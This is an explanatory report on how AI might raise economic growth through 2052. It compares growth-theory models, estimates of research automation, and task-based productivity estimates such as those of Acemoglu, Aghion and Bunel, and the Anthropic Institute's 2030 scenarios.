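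Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over progressively harder ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually do all of it. If the supply of ever harder tasks is large enough, people always have work, and wages may rise forever. Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes a baseline in which full automation takes 20 years and an aggressive case in which it takes five. Growth in these scenarios reaches 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Korinek and Suh took the dates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, so the 18% figure depends on that range and isn't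 further evidence for it.

Growth also depends on saving, which pays for the machines. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which the growth rate is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation. The lower rate is almost exactly what growth would be under business as usual.

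Researchers disagree about how much to trust such models outside the conditions that economists built them to explain. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that growth has accelerated this much before, and that countries catching up have often reached double-digit growth. The reply is that simplifications that were harmless in the original setting may fail in a new one. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* similarly treats Erdil and Besiroglu's review as a useful thought experiment with a limited method. These models show that explosive growth is possible if AI can cheaply do most work, but they are much less informative about how likely that is by 2052.

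### How tightly do weak links bind?

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call tasks that limit total output "weak links". They set the elasticity across tasks at 0.3, below the 0.5 used in the worked example. Their main evidence is a large set of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and more recent papers find between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity across tasks should be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms changing which tasks machines do.

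The case is strong for an elasticity below one but weaker for exactly 0.3. The estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some tasks and firms had limited time to reorganize. Over decades, people also find ways around bottlenecks. For example, shops that could not make cashiers much faster introduced self-service checkouts. Jones and Tonetti count such changes as better ways of doing the same task, so the disagreement may become one about how fast machines improve at the hardest tasks.

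Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business from 1950 to 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. Past growth therefore relied on giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks.

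These numbers depend heavily on the estimated pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's tasks and estimate, decade by decade, whether machines did them. If automation was actually half as fast as the tool estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

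They also give two examples of weak links. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so producing unlimited software for free would raise GDP by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

Both examples assume that nothing else changes, so displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. This assumption matters little for software but a great deal for cognitive work. If the displaced workers took up the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double, and GDP would rise by about 48% in the same formula. If capital eventually doubled as well, GDP would be about 2.4 times its original level, which would be more than enough for a light take-off if the same happened worldwide. Accountants will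 not all become good nurses or electricians, so the true gain is probably well below that, but it could still exceed the earlier estimate of less than 20%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports an earlier set of figures in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reads the fastest case as 13% growth by 2040 and calls even that too slow, because the simulation doesn't allow for automation as early as Bayesian Investor expects. Weak links delay an explosion in this model, but they don't rule out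 growth far above 4.2% before 2052.

Growth could not accelerate permanently if some tasks always needed people. Suppose machines did 95% of tasks at no cost but could never do the other 5%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would be 3.6 times higher even if no workers moved to the remaining tasks, but long-run growth would then depend on how fast people improved at those tasks. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. A light take-off to 2052 is easier to reach, because a large one-off rise in output would be enough.

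### Would falling prices cancel the gains?

The Metaculus forecasters' worry about falling prices was partly justified, because products that get cheaper usually lose weight in real GDP. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a group of products that starts with 25% of spending, the first tenfold fall in their price raises real output by 45% and cuts their share of spending to under 10%. A second tenfold fall raises output by 14%, and a third by less than 5%. However far the price falls, the total gain never exceeds 78%, the same factor of 1.78 as before. Measured output keeps all of the earlier gains, but growth fades unless other things start to get cheaper too.

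Computers seem to have followed this path. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, as firms found new uses for them, and has since dropped to 3.0%. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but it doesn't establish the exact value, because new uses raise the share while falling prices lower it.

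Using GDP per person to test for a light take-off will miss some real benefits. A free chatbot has no price, so GDP barely captures its benefit to users, except where it helps a business produce more. Statistical agencies may also miss improvements in quality. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider effect on productivity.

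### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but regard growth above 10% in advanced economies as extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They are answering people such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested 10–15% a year. Moll has also bet money against growth of 15% in any year to 2033, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together:

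1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The first condition looks the most doubtful within 15 years, given how long factories took to reorganize around electricity. Regulation could slow automation further, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that holding AI back for long would require cooperation between countries that all have strong reasons to use it. GATE suggests that quickly automating well under half of all tasks might be enough for double-digit growth.

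The second condition is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. Spending may shift to messy jobs, to services in which people value human contact, and to land and other scarce inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that such objections rarely come with numbers, and that many of them underestimate an AI that could do nearly everything. This is a fair complaint about explosive growth in particular, since anyone who cites a bottleneck should estimate how much growth it still allows.

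The third condition concerns demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's warning that people who lose their jobs also stop buying. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving, but most of the lost sales fall on its rivals, so firms together automate more than is good for them or their workers. The usual reply is that the lost wages become profits or savings from lower prices, which someone else can spend or invest. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that the problem can persist even then if the economy adjusts slowly. The problem therefore seems more likely to disrupt a rapid transition than to hold growth down for decades.

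On the fourth condition, weak links increase the danger. Jones points out that when every link matters, damage to just one, such as the financial system, can do great harm. The fifth condition concerns research, which can make growth feed on itself. It may not be necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that building cheap digital workers could produce 30% growth with no technological progress. Requiring all five conditions is therefore probably too strict, though each reflects a real obstacle.

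Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast. They suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time seems like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. Even Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for Anthropic's institute, get double-digit growth only in their extreme case.

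This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on a sense of what is normal. In 2000 few people would have guessed that income per person in China would more than quadruple in 19 years. China was catching up with richer countries, and no frontier economy has grown nearly as fast. But if AI could do most work, past growth at the frontier would be a poor guide to what counts as "a lot".

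A baseline of 4–5% is very optimistic by historical standards. It would roughly triple growth in the rich countries, which averaged 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2019. These countries produce about half of world output, so growth of 4.5% there would raise world growth by about 1.5 points, to 3.5%, if growth in poorer countries did not change. Growth of 3.5% a year from the end of 2026 would bring world GDP per person to about $46,000 in 2052. For the world to grow by 4.2% a year, growth in poorer countries would also have to rise, by about 1.4 points.

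## Growth theory: automating research

Each round of automating production raises output once, but lasting growth needs a continuing supply of new ideas, most of which people still produce. If AI took over research, the supply of ideas would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and extra output could fund more research. The effect on growth would depend mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

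### How much research does growth need?

In the standard equation for ideas, growth depends on research input S (roughly, the number of researchers) and on the level of TFP already reached, A:

growth in TFP = c × S × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth, and doubling their number would double the growth rate for good. Many economists have built models on that assumption. If β is above zero, research input has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady, and in the long run

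growth in TFP = growth in research input ÷ β

In semi-endogenous growth models, research inside the economy produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research input can expand, which has usually depended on population. Open Philanthropy's study gives a probability of about 75% that such models explain the steady growth of the past century.

Recent calibrations, including the one by Korinek and colleagues, set β at 3.1. Research input must then grow by 3.1% a year for TFP to grow by 1% a year, and by 9.3% a year for TFP to grow by 3%. The table applies the same rule to the three paths for the world.

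| Path | TFP growth a year | Research growth needed a year | Research input in 2052 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.7 |
| Business as usual | 1.3% | 4.1% | 2.9 |
| Light take-off | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.7 |

A single jump in research input raises TFP growth sharply at first, but the boost fades. Suppose TFP is growing by 1% a year, and research input doubles overnight, then keeps growing at its old rate. TFP growth doubles to 2%, then sinks back towards 1% as the easier ideas run out. TFP ends up 2^(1/3.1) times as high as it would have been, a gain of 25%. The gain is about 8% after ten years and reaches half its full size after roughly 18 years.

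For the world to reach $60,000 per person in 2052 through research alone, research input would have to jump now to about five times its normal path and stay there. This estimate is rough and somewhat optimistic, since it assumes that every country uses new ideas immediately and that investment keeps up.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures American research input as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, this input has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen somewhat, so growth per unit of research has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. These data imply a β of 3.4, slightly above the 3.1 used later.

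The decline also appears within particular fields, so it isn't just a result of research spreading over more products. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Among large American firms that report research spending, research productivity fell in more than 85% of cases. The rate varies widely between crops. β is between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, depending on how research is counted, but one of the two estimates for cotton is negative, which means that research got easier.

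Chips have a β of only 0.2, despite the 18-fold rise in researchers. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7% a year, and β is the second rate divided by the first. At that value, doubling research input would eventually make chips 32 times as dense, while doubling it across the whole economy would raise TFP by 25%. Automating chip research could therefore matter far more than automating an average piece of research, if the old pattern holds.

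Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual explanation that growth slowed because ideas became harder to find. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised productivity faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after they controlled for patents declined.

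The dispute matters for AI because, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, the remedy is to add a great many more researchers if the only problem is that each one now achieves less. If something else is holding firms back, AI researchers won't remove it. The two sets of findings are less opposed than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues count an idea by how much it raises productivity, so a large number of minor patents would add little to their total. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If the link between patents and productivity has held steady, more inventions should still raise output, even if other causes of slow growth remain.

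### Breaking the link with population

According to Open Philanthropy, growth accelerated before about 1880 because new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people.

Research input kept growing because more people went to university and a larger share of workers went into research. Jones argues that these trends, together with a better allocation of talent, have held American growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, so growth could slow markedly once they end. Many more people could still become researchers, both in China and India and in groups that barriers once kept out of research and invention, such as women. But these are one-time additions too, and population growth is slowing.

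AI could restore the old loop with machines in place of people, because companies can build more computers much faster than a society can raise and educate more scientists. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A light take-off requires research input to double only about every eight years. But computing power is only one of the things that research needs, so this comparison overstates how fast AI can increase research input.

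### When does the loop speed up without limit?

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, growth depends on how each improvement a machine makes to itself affects the next one. Growth fades if each improvement makes the next one harder, but accelerates without limit if each makes the next one easier by enough. In the second case, capability in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. That couldn't happen in a real economy, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

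Suppose AI does all research and each AI researcher costs a fixed amount of output, so that research input rises in proportion to output. When capital receives a third of income, raising TFP by 1% eventually raises output, and therefore research, by 1.5%. In the equation for ideas, research would have to rise by 3.1% to offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas, so growth fades. The feedback from output to research still amplifies other gains. Doubling research input would eventually raise TFP by 54% with this feedback, compared with 25% without it.

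Automating production strengthens the loop, because output then responds more strongly to TFP. Growth accelerates without limit if

1 ÷ (1 − capital's share of income) > β

With β at 3.1, capital's share must exceed 68%. In a model without bottlenecks, this requires automating about half of the production work that people now do, as well as all research. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of the theory that automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but might not produce one alone. If machines could do all production work, the condition would hold for any finite β, which is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth usually explodes in standard models once machines can replace labour.

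The threshold is easier to cross within AI research itself. Better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips. A 1% improvement provides about 1% more researchers, so the loop explodes if β for algorithms is below one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. But many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a thousand researchers can't always do in one day what one researcher could do in a thousand days. This could delay an explosion even if the test is met.

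Forethought's March 2025 research note *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. It gives about 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. These are judgments about AI progress, and a better AI model raises GDP only when people use it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model of the economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, long-run growth doubles when that share reaches 8% and becomes explosive once it passes 13%. Doubling the usual 2% growth rate to 4% would come very close to a light take-off.

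The 13% threshold is far below the 50% that the simpler calculation requires, probably in large part because chips have a low β. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

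These thresholds depend on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution across tasks is one. If it is below one, bottlenecks in production and research weaken the loop. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks are important, but show that AI can overcome them if it takes on new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to show explosive growth. Crossing the 13% threshold would therefore be of little help in predicting growth by 2052. The six-year simulation is better read as an illustration of what the equations allow than as a forecast.

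### Research that needs laboratories and trials

In Korinek and colleagues' model of the American economy, research automation raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the scenario where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. In that scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Research input rises by the same proportion, because research gets the same share of GDP at any given date with or without AI. The extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by only 0.6% by 2030.

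Part of the reason is the short horizon. Another is that AI in the model speeds up only cognitive work, so physical steps hold research back. Korinek and colleagues warn that their figure is "likely a lower bound", because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The model can't produce an explosion under any assumptions about AI's progress. The result is good evidence that research automation won't raise GDP much by 2030 merely by making the economy richer, but weak evidence about what happens if AI becomes a far cheaper researcher.

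A rough calculation shows how physical work limits the gains from AI. Suppose half of research spending goes on thinking, coding and writing, and AI makes all of that free. With an elasticity of 0.5 between this work and physical work, research input doubles. If the people and money released can all move to laboratories and trials, it quadruples. That is still less than the fivefold increase that would bring $60,000 per person by 2052, although cheaper physical work, or extra research spending as output grows, could close the gap. If AI could do two-thirds of the work instead of half, research input would rise threefold to ninefold, depending on how much of the released people and money could move.

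### Discoveries and output in 2026

AI can now do some of the hardest purely intellectual research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already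 know. But mathematics is close to the best case for automated research, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer.

AI is also getting better at experimental research, at least when the experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. By this measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Using less than half the computing power to get the same result is roughly equivalent to having more than twice as much computing power for experiments.

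But TasteVal sets the problem in advance, and choosing worthwhile problems is a large part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Models have improved since that test in August, but the result suggests that people may still need to choose the direction of research after AI can do most of the work.

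Medicine moves much more slowly. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine, a drug company, gave the first dose in a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. AI may find candidate drugs faster, but people still have to take them long enough to show whether they work. More trials may not help much either. Bloom and colleagues found that each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one by 2006.

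Many important discoveries add little to GDP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change how factories make goods, and a drug that gives retired people five more years of good health barely raises output per person. TFP rises when firms adopt cheaper production methods or sell better products. AI research on chips and software can reach the market within a few years, because the companies doing the research also sell the results. Discoveries in materials, energy or medicine usually need new plants, trials or permits first. Work in these fields that AI completes around 2030 could therefore raise output well before 2052, but would probably contribute almost nothing by 2032.

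## Estimates built from the tasks AI can do

If automated research adds little to output by 2032, any boost to growth before then has to come from AI doing ordinary work more cheaply. Economists estimate this boost by multiplying the number of tasks AI can affect by the saving on each one. Most use the same formula, but their estimates of extra US growth range from about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, almost entirely because they use different inputs.

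### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the underlying result in 1978. When a task gets cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of all costs times the percentage saving. Suppose a task accounts for 2% of costs and becomes 30% cheaper. The same workers and machines can then produce about 0.6% more, because the resources that the task no longer needs can do something else. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives

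TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where firms use it × saving per task

The formula includes labour's share because these estimates count savings on wages, which make up only 50–60% of costs. For a given saving, the TFP gain is the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. The formula overstates large gains because tasks tend to take up a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. This error is usually minor. In one example from Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, while the exact solution is 2.9%.

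Two omissions matter more. The formula leaves out new products because it assumes the economy keeps doing today's tasks. It also leaves out the extra machines and buildings that firms install once they become more productive. The second omission is easy to correct, since each 1% increase in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5%.

### A tenfold gap between two estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With a 27% saving on each, TFP would rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade. He thought even this might be too high because the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the upper limit to 0.53% to allow for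 harder ones.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers' inputs. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
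|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 10 | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from different estimates of the share of tasks that AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated jobs task by task on whether a language model could save a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study based on the abilities jobs require, a much looser test. They concede that this study doesn't measure shares of GDP, but assume that its figure is similar to the GDP share.

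The next largest difference is in the share of suitable tasks where using AI would pay. Both papers started from research on computer vision, which put that share at 23% at the costs of the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument, since computing costs have been falling for decades. But both papers rely on evidence about machines that recognize images, which is a weak guide to machines that write and program.

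Aghion and Bunel's full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points of TFP growth a year, which puts Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom. They say 0.68 could be too low, because it leaves out research, or too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out.

### The estimates in common units

Goldman Sachs produced the most quoted high estimate in March 2023. According to Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, it assumes that AI affects about two-thirds of American jobs and could take over up to a quarter of current work. Labour productivity then grows almost 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years. Those ten years begin only once most businesses have adopted AI, which in Goldman's historical pattern happens about twenty years after a technology's breakthrough. The bank's own growth forecasts included a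 much smaller effect, with AI adding 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

Economists at the OECD estimate AI's effect industry by industry. A gain in one industry also lowers costs for the firms that buy from it, which raises the total gain. But industries with little to gain from AI may take up a growing share of spending, which lowers average growth. Their November 2024 paper, *Miracle or Myth*, estimated that AI would add 0.4–0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) estimated 0.4–1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries. The range reflects slow, medium and fast adoption.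 SUERF's policy brief on the same work gives 0.2–0.8 points for countries such as Italy and Japan. The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and finds up to 0.9 points of TFP growth.

Two American budget groups expect far less. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption path drawn from earlier technologies, and estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office projected in February 2026 that TFP would grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, partly because of AI.

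In the last column of the table, each point of TFP counts as 1.5 points of output per worker. If hours per person don't change, growth in GDP per person rises by the same amount.

| Estimate | Date | Place and period | Published figure | Extra growth in output per worker, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, research estimate | 2023 (history) | US, ten years after wide adoption | Almost 1.5 points, labour productivity | 1.5 |
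| Goldman Sachs, growth forecast | 2023 (history) | US, 2034 only | 0.4 points, GDP | 0.4 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 (history) | US, ten years | 0.7% in total, TFP | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 (history) | Rich countries, ten years | 6.8% in total, TFP | 1.0 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 2024 (history) | US, ten years | 0.4–0.9 points, labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| OECD paper on the G7 | 2025 | US and Britain, ten years | 0.4–1.3 points, labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
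| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | US, to 2035 | 1.5% in total, GDP | 0.15 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2026 | US, to 2036 | 0.1 points, TFP | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2026 | US, ten years | Up to 0.9 points, TFP | Up to 1.4 |

These estimates are less independent than they seem. Penn Wharton reuses the 23% from the computer vision study. An IMF study of Europe that Cunningham describes uses Acemoglu's exposure, adoption and savings figures unchanged, and gets a higher yearly rate mainly because it spreads the gains over five years instead of ten. The Bank for International Settlements reports GDP almost 30% higher after a decade, but it assumed a boost of 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman's estimate.

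None of the estimates would produce a light take-off. The highest would lift growth per person in the United States from about 2% to 3.5% for ten years. Given the US share of world output, that would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to world growth. Goldman also estimated a 7% gain for the whole world over ten years, which would raise world GDP per person in 2052 from $31,700 under business as usual to about $33,900.

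### Which inputs are out of date

The estimates from 2023 and 2024 are based on what AI could do then. The most outdated is Acemoglu's assumption that AI might affect 20% of tasks within a decade, which now looks much too low. Korinek and colleagues cite a measure of the work people were already using Claude for in late 2025. It came to 14% of American tasks, even though it counted assistance at half weight and excluded other companies' AI. Goldman assumed that AI could handle tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, which is hard to defend for intellectual work given AI's recent results in mathematics.

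Aghion and Bunel's 60% is a reasonable upper limit. About 62% of American workers have cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), so 60% would cover nearly all of their work.

The adoption figures have held up better, perhaps by luck. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was used for only about 10% of the work it could do. Firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. AI therefore does about 1.4% of American work (10% of the 14%), well below the 4.6% that Acemoglu allowed for by the mid-2030s. With gains of 35–57% on that work, the formula implies that AI has so far raised the level of American TFP by about 0.3%.

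The saving per task is the hardest input to judge. The 27% and 40% came from trials with early models. Estimates from real conversations with Claude are far higher, implying that people finish tasks about five times as fast. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing methods, reports that Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to such data and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Trials remain the safer basis for the average task, because people tend to bring an AI the tasks it does well, and someone still has to check the answer and put it to use.

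### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published the most detailed recent exercise in September 2026. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States to the start of 2030. All three start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. The inputs for 2030 are assumptions chosen to span the range of published views.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
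|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity where AI does or assists the work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
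| Weight of a displaced worker's search outside cognitive jobs (own field = 1) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The last two inputs determine how much unemployment the change causes, and that unemployment lowers output somewhat. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% and GDP ends 32% above its path without AI. If wages in cognitive jobs adjusted instantly, unemployment would stay near 3% and GDP would end 37% above that path.

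The next table shows the results as growth per person, assuming the population grows 0.33% a year, the same rate as the model's labour force. Growth rates are changes in logarithms, which are slightly lower than ordinary percentages when growth is very fast.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
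| TFP in 2030, above the path without AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth per person in the year to 2030 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Growth per person, yearly average 2024–2030 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 6.3% |

The modest change scenario is business as usual. Under substantial change, growth passes the light take-off's 4.2% by the final year, but its average since 2024 is well below that. Under extreme change, both the final-year rate and the average pass 4.2%. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the 2026 figures are of very little use in judging which is closest to reality.

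If no other country benefited, the American gains would add about one-sixth as much to world growth as to American growth. Substantial change would add about 0.6 points to world growth in the year to 2030. Extreme change would add about 2.3 points and bring world growth to roughly 4.3% that year. The extreme scenario is the only one in which the United States alone could lift world growth to the take-off rate, even briefly.

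The "Substantial change" scenario is closer to the older estimates than its 5.4% GDP growth suggests. MIT Stone Center calculates that the scenario's TFP gain averages 0.51 percentage points a year, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. GDP growth reaches 5.4% partly because the gains come late in the period and partly because automation attracts capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, and this extra capital accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain in GDP.

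That much investment may be harder for the whole world than for one country. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds more strongly to higher returns than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, partly because companies can finance computing equipment from abroad. The world as a whole can't borrow from abroad. If capital responded a third as strongly, the substantial gain would fall from 8.3% to 6.4% and the extreme gain from 32% to 21%.

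Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not a forecast. They stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic runs the institute that published the work and sells the AI whose effects are being estimated, which is a reason for care, particularly with inputs based on the use of Claude. But the modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version of the model.

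### A higher level or faster growth

These estimates all describe a rise in the level of output. GDP grows faster while AI spreads. Once firms use AI wherever it is profitable, growth returns to its old rate, but the economy stays richer than it would have been without AI. Aghion and Bunel call this effect transitory and contrast it with a permanent rise in growth, which they think could come only from AI producing new ideas.

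In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, GDP in 2035 is 1.5% higher than it would be without AI. The gain almost doubles over the next twenty years and reaches 3.7% in 2075. AI's boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades to an average of about 0.07 points from 2035 to 2055 and about 0.04 over the following twenty years.

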